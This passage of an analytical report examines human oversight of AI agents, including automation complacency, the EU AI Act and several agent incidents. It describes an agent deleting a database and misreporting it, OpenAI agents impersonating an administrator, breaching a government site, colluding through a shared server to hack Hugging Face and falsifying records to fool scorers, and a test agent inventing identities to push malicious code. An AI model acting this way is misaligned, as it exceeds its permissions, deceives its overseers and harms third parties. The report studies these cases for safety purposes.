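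The pilot illustrates Feng and colleagues' point, since the company can change the physicians' role from approver to something close to observer without changing the AI. On Mitchell and colleagues' scale, the system would stay near the bottom throughout, because it chooses between paths that people set in advance. The pilot also complicates Feng and colleagues' scheme a little. The user is the patient, but a doctor gives the approval, so an agent's level depends on whose involvement one counts.

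To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. These conditions are sensible, but a first stage of 100 patients is too small to establish much. A system that agreed with physicians only 92% of the time would still have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% on 100 prescriptions. Finding no serious harm in 100 patients would rule out only rates of serious harm much above 3%, and finding none in 500 would rule out rates much above 0.6%. Nolla says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

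Sampling in the third stage would catch common mistakes much better than rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five contain an error that produces no reported side effect. A 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including any of them. For acne creams this is probably acceptable, because most mistakes are mild and a patient can stop using the product. Narrow permissions and reversible actions provide most of the protection for patients, which makes the looser review reasonable.

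Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic lets an AI renew prescriptions for a much longer list of drugs. The list has 192 medicines for chronic conditions, including diabetes and depression, and physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The larger number of reviews is appropriate to the higher stakes. In May, Doctronic published results from the first five months. The AI's decisions generally matched physicians' judgement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, but the sample was small, the figures came from the company's own physicians, and doctors were still reviewing the AI's work.

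Nolla hopes to widen its own list. Its chief medical adviser told KSL that he would like to treat patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating conditions such as influenza and urinary tract infections. If the company added riskier treatments during the third stage, the AI would gain permissions just as physicians were checking less of its work, and evidence about acne creams would be of little use in judging whether that was safe. The state can refuse such a change, and it receives monthly reports. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output, which gives Nolla a reason to care about mistakes that sampling misses. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the state can't waive federal law, and asked whether the system counts as a medical device that needs federal review.

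Utah has since added other health pilots to its programme. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the three newest, including Nolla's, could eventually provide medication or care plans without human review.

### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should build fully autonomous AI systems. They think semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit. They considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and found many foreseeable harms from giving up all control and no clear benefit. Their evidence is largely published arguments, product descriptions and examples, so it supports the view that risk rises with autonomy but can't show by how much.

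They also describe a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and the error was discovered only because people compared different warning systems.

The paper defines full autonomy inconsistently. Under its table of levels, any agent that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous, which would include Claude Code, Codex and the puzzle agent. Programmers use such agents every day. Elsewhere the paper limits the term to agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". On that reading, a coding agent in a sandbox is only semi-autonomous, and the proposal forbids much less. People would then have to decide which constraints are good enough, and that decision depends more on the agent's permissions and resources than on whether it writes code.

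The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also somewhat at odds with the rest of the paper. Mitchell and colleagues accept that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance, and that more autonomous ones may find new solutions to environmental problems. Some of those gains might well continue at full autonomy. Feng and colleagues add that human involvement can make results worse when the material is too complex for the user to follow. They expect the risks of fully autonomous agents to outweigh the benefits in most cases, but think that careful development may be justified inside a closed environment. Some decisions, such as whether to inflate a car's airbag, must also be made too quickly to ask a person first.

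In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) respond to the objection that people are a bottleneck and that removing them would speed up progress. They argue that this would make people redundant and take away their sense of value and their autonomy. That is a reason to care about more than speed, but it doesn't dispute that delays can do serious harm, as they would if an approval step held up a useful drug for a year and patients who needed it went without.

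Despite their similar titles, the two papers oppose different things. Adewumi and colleagues call an AI fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. A coding agent that works overnight on a task someone gave it would not meet this definition, even if it wrote and ran thousands of programs. Far fewer people want to build the kind of AI that Adewumi and colleagues oppose, so their position is easier to defend and rules out less of what companies do now.

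The case for semi-autonomy also depends on how much control people really keep. Feng and colleagues observe that an agent that can earn money on its own and one that can do so after a single click pose similar risks. An approval step helps only if the approver notices errors. The false missile alarm strongly supports human judgement because a mistaken response would have been catastrophic and irreversible, and because people had independent information to check the alarm. It gives much less support to requiring approval of every fare search. Human control matters most where a mistake would be large and permanent, so a ban based on those two features would be better targeted than one based on autonomy alone.

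Microsoft has proposed building a preference for human control into the models themselves. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes a draft the company published in September for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail a task rather than work around the rules. GPT-5.5 behaved this way when it reported a budget shortfall instead of taking another team's credits.

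A rule of this kind could cover methods that no one thought to forbid, which permissions and spending caps often can't. But a code of conduct works only if training makes the model follow it, including in situations unlike those it trained on, while a cap applies whatever the model tries to do. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

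## Why human supervision weakens under partial autonomy

Engineers used partial autonomy in chemical plants and cockpits for decades before anyone tried it with language models, and they learned that it predictably weakens human supervision. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder for the person who remains responsible.

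### Bainbridge's argument

If designers think human operators are unreliable, they automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which are usually the hard ones. A plant's normal running follows predictable rules, but a breakdown may not. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent a long time only watching may perform like a novice. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual. She worried even more about the next generation of operators,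 who would never have the chance to learn by running plants by hand, as the first supervisors of automated plants had.

The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once has much less information to act on.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Alarms can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A good automatic controller may also hide a fault by compensating for it until the controller can no longer do so.

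Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in the operator's job. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The operator can't check each one in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

The same thing could happen to a traveller whose agent has booked every trip for two years. The traveller would no longer know what a June flight to Lisbon should cost, so they wouldn't notice a bad fare. But most agents, unlike aircraft, can pause without harming anyone, and Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Taking over in a hurry is therefore less of a problem with most agents, but it is still hard to notice that something is wrong.

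Later experiments mostly support her. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments in which people did tasks such as process control or air traffic control with varying amounts of automation. More automation went with better routine performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. In the nine experiments that also measured how well people did the job by hand after the automation broke down, more automation went with worse performance, with a correlation of −0.34.

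The loss was greatest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. In experiments that compared systems that did and did not select actions, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, though only two experiments measured it. A tool that recommends a particular flight is already selecting an action, so people may become less able to handle a task before a system does anything by itself.

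Most of the participants were students doing simulated tasks. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. The pooled results are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it will be in a given job.

### What happened when cars began to drive themselves

The argument has been tested on public roads. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona, when a woman began pushing her bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds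 left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking if that could only make a crash less severe, and to rely on the operator in the driver's seat to take over.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before the car struck and killed the pedestrian.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It ruled out fatigue, inexperience and ignorance of how the system worked, and called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention that sets in when a system seems to be working well. Uber had made such lapses more dangerous by removing the second operator from its test cars and switching off Volvo's own emergency braking. The company could have checked recordings to see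 whether operators were following its procedures, but it rarely did.

In March 2026, the agency reached similar conclusions about two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. According to Collision Repair Mag, the agency found that both drivers failed to respond partly because they relied too much on the system, although one had also been drinking and speeding.

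*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) describes two studies of how drivers usually behave, which crash investigations can't show because they start from failures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, ran the studies with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 volunteers each drove a Volvo for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often when the car's partial automation was on than when it was off. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system.

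In the second study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. Its Autopilot system reminded drivers to touch the wheel when it sensed no steering force, then gave stronger warnings if they didn't respond. Over about 12,000 miles, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of stronger warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel, so they looked away from the road and did other things more often around the time of each reminder, even though the drop in stronger warnings alone would suggest they had become more attentive.

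It's less clear that this distraction causes more crashes overall. IIHS (2024) found that Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, while those with only collision warning, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer. But the apparent benefit of partial automation was the same on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it, and the cars that had it were also more likely to have good headlights. The records didn't show whether the system was on when a car crashed. IIHS found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and the same data don't show that it causes them. Laboratory and road studies of attention have also produced conflicting results (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

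Cars with nobody at the wheel have a clearer record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often. These results suggest that putting a person in charge does not always make a system safer. But Waymo had to build a car that could handle emergencies without anyone grabbing the wheel. Removing the supervisor from a car that still needed one, such as Uber's test car, would not have made it safer. The results apply only to the vehicles in the study.

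Designers can also try to keep drivers occupied, for example by letting them make small steering adjustments without switching the partial automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cars that allow this were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. Drivers may not act as they say they would in a survey, but keeping them involved fits Bainbridge's argument, because a person who still does part of the job stays in practice.

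### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

The 93% acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would accept 99% of requests if 99% were harmless and useful. Users probably rejected many of the other 7% because they wanted the work done differently. To measure users' attention, a researcher would need to find out how many harmful requests they accept, perhaps by planting some among the ordinary ones.

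Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

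The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over several months. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. *AI Agent Autonomy*, which has more recent figures from jellyfishresearch, reports that the longest one in a thousand lasted more than an hour and that over 80% of long-running turns had little supervision. Jellyfish sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, so its customers may not be typical.

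Anthropic interprets its figures as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. The reasons for interruptions partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which a user could hardly do without following the work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions doesn't look like neglect, since results improved over the same period.

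The same numbers have other possible explanations. The interruption rate could rise even while the total number of corrections fell, because new users can stop a bad action by refusing an approval request, while users who have switched off those requests can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the product enough to keep using it. Above all, a 9% interruption rate doesn't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. Tesla's drivers also responded more skilfully to the car as they paid less attention to the road.

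In the study's data on other companies' agents, which reach Claude through Anthropic's public interface, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise least on the tasks where an agent has the most opportunities to go wrong.

These numbers come from one company, Anthropic, which earns money when people use its agents more. For privacy reasons, its researchers couldn't read most of the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it. They checked some of the results and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower. They also couldn't link separate actions through Anthropic's public interface into complete jobs, or see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work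 afterwards. The study is good evidence that people give agents more freedom as they gain experience, but it doesn't show whether they also miss more harmful actions, because the researchers didn't count those.

Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. These questions direct the user's attention to places where the model is unsure, but they don't help with a mistake the model doesn't recognise, such as confidently misreading which Friday the traveller meant.

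### How much work reviewing takes

Suppose an agent makes 200 approval requests a day, 1% of them are harmful, and a person needs one minute to review each properly.

| | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 200 | 2,000 |
| Harmful requests a day | 2 | 20 |
| Reviewing time a day | 3 hours 20 minutes | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| Harmful actions missed if the reviewer catches 90% | 0.2, or one every five days | 2 |
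| Harmful actions missed if the reviewer catches 50% | 1 | 10 |

Reviewing one agent's requests takes more than 40% of an eight-hour day. Ten agents would need more than four full-time reviewers who never took a break, which would use up much of the labour the agents were supposed to save. If one person reviewed all 2,000 requests instead, they would have about 14 seconds for each. The detection rate would probably drop, so the two rows of missed actions are better seen as the same reviewer under different workloads than as a good reviewer and a bad one.

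Weak supervision matters less when the agent rarely makes harmful requests. In the same calculation, an agent that made a harmful request only 0.1% of the time would cause 0.2 harmful actions a day with no reviewer, the same as the original agent with a reviewer who catches 90%. Bainbridge's argument implies that the safer agent's reviewer would become less vigilant, since a harmful request would arrive only once every five days. Even so, the total number of harmful actions could fall. Weak supervision would still matter if the agent's remaining failures were much worse than the ones it no longer makes, for example if it stopped making small mistakes but still occasionally deleted a company's records.

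Another way to reduce the workload is to have software review the requests first. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks potentially risky actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or that the user didn't authorise. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and consult the user. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, and the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and the system let 17% through.

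With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only cases that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Software doesn't get tired after half an hour, but it has to guess what the user intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A user who read the command would be unlikely to make that mistake, because they know what they meant by the request.

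Combining a filter with human review could work better than either alone. Suppose a filter passes the riskiest 5% of the ten agents' 2,000 daily requests to a person, and these 100 requests include 83% of the harmful ones. The person reads them in 100 minutes. About one in six is harmful, often enough to keep a reviewer alert. If the reviewer catches 90% of those, about five harmful actions a day get through, compared with 10 for a tired reviewer who looks at everything. A careful team that reads all 2,000 requests would miss only two, but would spend 20 times as long. Anthropic says its auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

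### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act will make human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to:

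- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse what it produces
- stop it safely, for instance with a stop button

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, companies and public bodies that use such systems also have a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

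None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them (National Law Review). The rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment now start on December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery start on August 2, 2028. An agent that books flights or writes ordinary software would probably not count as high-risk.

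The law recognises complacency but is less clear about how to prevent it. Uber's operator in Tempe knew the system well enough and had a working brake pedal, but she wasn't paying attention, and being aware of automation bias doesn't keep a person attentive. The requirement for support could help if regulators interpret it to mean enough time and a manageable workload. One critic in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, complains that too many people regard human oversight as a panacea.

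Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets its strictest requirement for systems that identify people remotely by their physical features, such as face recognition cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this for police and border work if they consider it disproportionate. If each person independently catches half of the false matches, together they catch three quarters. They will catch fewer if each relies on the other to check carefully, which is presumably why the law requires separate checks.

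### Whether to require approval for every action

Apart from that rule, Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. In a February study, Anthropic argues that no law should, because such a requirement would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It says regulators should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene.

The calculation of review time supports the first half of this argument. A company required to approve 2,000 actions a day would be tempted to hire one person to click a button every 14 seconds. The record of approvals would then make its supervision look much better than it was.

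Anthropic's alternative is harder to defend because it relies on monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people did worst. Monitoring may be manageable for a 45-second turn, after which the user sees the result, but a 45-minute turn is longer than people can keep an effective watch when little happens. The study also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, since a programmer can test code before releasing it. A lawyer or doctor may need as much expertise to check an agent's work as to do it, so habits that work for programmers are weak grounds for deciding what the law should require in a hospital.

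Compulsory approval has two advantages over monitoring. An inspector can easily verify that the approval step exists, whereas "in a position to intervene" is open to interpretation. Approval also comes before the action, which matters when the action is irreversible. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions would keep both advantages and give the reviewer much less work. Anthropic found that 0.8% of actions were irreversible. At that rate, ten agents taking a total of 2,000 actions a day would produce about 16 that needed approval. A person could review all of them in an eight-hour day, spending half an hour on each, provided that the software picked out the right 16.

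## What agents have done beyond their instructions

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) judged that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, "but not at levels that would enable" it. A system would have to combine the abilities to evade oversight, carry out long plans and block people's attempts to regain control. Researchers had seen crude versions of these abilities in laboratories, but the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. There was limited evidence that agents would collude. The report also warned that agents make it harder for people to intervene in time.

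Five incidents from 2025 and 2026 test these judgements. They appear in rough order of severity, starting with an accident that a careless employee could have caused.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. According to his public posts, he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it could still write to the live database, and it ran a command that erased records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin noticed the loss himself. The agent wrongly told him the deletion could not be undone, but he recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

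The freeze was only an instruction in the model's input, and the agent still had permission to delete records. Replit's remedy was the right one because it didn't depend on the agent following instructions better. The false report about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion, because an owner who relies on the agent to assess the damage may give up on data that can still be recovered.

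### A wiki and a government website

In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on their tasks. On May 26 they began making some edits under an administrator's name, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). They also created an account whose name looked the same as the administrator's but used a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one. The takeover became public only in September, although OpenAI seems to have known about it for months.

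In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian public health website during an internal evaluation. It had the harmless task of looking up answers and statistics about Australia on the internet. When websites kept blocking its requests, the agent found a way around the blocks and reached non-public files behind a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It also wrote files to an internal server. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that it "didn't accept no for an answer", as quoted in ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026).

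The known harm is small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and says the agent saw only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The delay in discovering and reporting the breach is more troubling. The government's own systems did not detect it. OpenAI discovered it only in August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour, and told Australian officials on September 10, at least ten weeks after the breach. Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) adds that three other government sites may have been affected and that this could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

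In laboratory tests, agents took forbidden shortcuts most often when the official procedure could not work. The Australian agent was in a similar position, but the website it entered was real. A chatbot without internet access could at worst have made up the figures.

### Fake identities in a British test

During cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project that the public uses. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting another identity. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious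 code.

The institute said it had never before seen a model use such tricks on real people. The agent's use of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, first exposed it by setting off a security alert. To a person reading only its public messages, the agent would have looked like several helpful programmers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program and one known flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with other agents, but it could install software from a server they all shared.

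Agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another on that server and reach the internet through it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this began during training, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

| Date | What agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note on the shared server | |
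| Late May | Reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI's security team opened an incident, then rebuilt the server, which erased the board |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 10–12 | Found Hugging Face passwords online and broke into its systems | |
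| July 13 | Turned to OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion |
| July 19 | Gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion and said so publicly |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took complete control of one, and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's messaging system. They also copied some private evaluation data into a public data set. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

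#### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour, and they spent six days at the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

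The agents already had the answers to their tasks, though Cotra had expected to find that they were stealing them. Within four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task, according to a summary that Greenblatt (2026) published under the same title. But agents had concluded from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into that way, so many agents could not have done so. The agents therefore spent days looking for a way to make a cheat look legitimate. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for records that would show how the scorer worked.

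OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day, and the attack did not raise their scores.

OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts are compatible, since agents gave several reasons for taking part and OpenAI also describes how reasoning about the scorer kept them going. Either way, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no grievance against Hugging Face. One agent ended with the words "Yet goal solution" after writing about the risks of attacking a third party.

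Most of the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. The investigators attribute this partly to a general inclination to help other agents. One agent paused because its instructions did not cover real infrastructure, and another then posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few agents held back. One, quoted in the comments on the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the attack malicious and decided to avoid it.

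OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. It had trained some agents to delegate work to others, and thinks the habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. Attempts to probe the limits of the test environment also became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and the training then reinforced them. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with no acceptable way to give up kept working, and some of those that reasoned longest took the greatest risks.

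#### How good the evidence is

The investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, far more than outsiders usually see. But OpenAI limited their work to events up to July 13, so they did not examine the break-in at OpenAI itself. They could not run the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. There was far too much text for them to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was analysing.

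One LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, and another criticised its small team and narrow scope. These objections are fair, but they weaken the investigators' account of motives more than the figures of 1,200 and 700. Those figures are probably about right, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that the investigation's transcripts covered well over 95% of the board's activity. The account of motives depends more on which passages the AI model selected and how it summarised them.

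### Sorting the cases by cause

| Case | Main cause | What made it worse | Premise it supports most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Mistake | Permission to change live data | Action removes a human check |
| German wiki | Forbidden means | Contact between agents | Creativity makes actions hard to foresee |
| Australian portal | Forbidden means | Nobody noticed for weeks | Creativity makes actions hard to foresee |
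| British test | Forbidden means | Ability to contact real people | Creativity makes actions hard to foresee |
| Hugging Face | Forbidden means | Impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and contact between agents | Planning yields unwanted subgoals |

None of these five began with outside manipulation, though the Binance theft involved a hijacked AI tool. At Hugging Face, agents were also manipulating one another. An agent treated "GO" from a stranger much as it might have treated an instruction from its owner. Prompt injection exploits the same weakness. An attacker who had found the message board could presumably have posted there too.

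Excessive permission explains the Replit case much better than the July attack. The ExploitGym agents were given very narrow permissions, but they kept widening them through faults in the software meant to enforce the limits. Narrow permissions are still a good safeguard, but they depend on the security of every program that separates the agent from other systems, and agents that are good at hacking will look for the weakest one.

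The attack is the best evidence so far for the premise about subgoals. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable planners to seek these resources, and nobody had prompted the agents to do so with a contrived story about blackmail.

Self-preservation, the most famous subgoal on Bostrom's list, fits the agents' behavior much less well. Some agents volunteered to crash their own target programs, or to end their runs early, so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. A coordinating agent had "recruiters" look for agents with little computing budget left and press them to take part. A few of these agents had already seen their flag and reasoned that they had no score left to lose, but the sacrifice could not raise their scores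 either. Training in teamwork explains this better than the pursuit of each agent's assigned goal does, which suggests that a theory about single agents won't explain some of what groups of them do.

The July case also supports part of the premise about supervision. People saw warning signs in late May and again in early July, but the managers who handled the July outage did not know about the message board. This shows a failure to watch and pass on information, but it doesn't show that approval steps fail, because nobody was approving the agents' actions.

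### The February judgement after July

The July attack was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the research model. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them once it found out. The report's central judgement therefore still stands.

Several of the observations behind that judgement are out of date. In February the writers described agents as losing track of long tasks and often failing to adapt to obstacles, but in July agents kept up a joint project for days and repeatedly got past new barriers. As of February, there was also little evidence of collusion, which has since changed, and agents had disabled oversight mostly in simulations. In July about 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined contained falsified records of what an agent had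 done. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests of the method, meant to fool an automatic scorer and not a person. But the method worked, and people supervise agents partly through such scorers.

The claim that misbehaving models usually get caught needs the most revision. Hugging Face cut off the attackers within about three days after they found its passwords. At OpenAI, the alert that led to a full investigation came 68 days after the first note on its server, and the company learned of the Australian breach about two months after it happened. If people can regain control only after they notice a problem, such delays matter more as agents become faster and more capable.

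Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping sandboxes to cheat, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. But nobody has published the number of agent runs in which nothing went wrong. Even in July, the 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those OpenAI had started. The worst cases came from pre-release tests with reduced safeguards and, at OpenAI, many tasks that had no solution. They are a poor guide to how often a booking agent will misbehave, though they give a better idea of what a capable agent may do when it is stuck.

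### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Many news reports said these agents had "gone rogue", which Techdirt's Glyn Moody calls an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and obscures important issues. The phrase implies that the agents turned against their developer, but the July agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, using habits that OpenAI's training had strengthened.

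Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, objects to calling AI an agent in *AI is not an agent* (2025), a reply to Harari. She argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on itself, which machines cannot do. She sees AI as an advanced tool that should serve people's purposes and stay under their control. In her view, calling machines agents takes agency away from people. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she adds that this agency actually passes to those who design and control the machines.

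The events of July give this view considerable support. OpenAI's staff chose to reduce the safeguards, connected every sandbox to one server, and gave agents tasks they could not complete. They also resumed testing after an outage without fully understanding its cause. Headlines about rogue AI leave out these decisions, which a company might well prefer.

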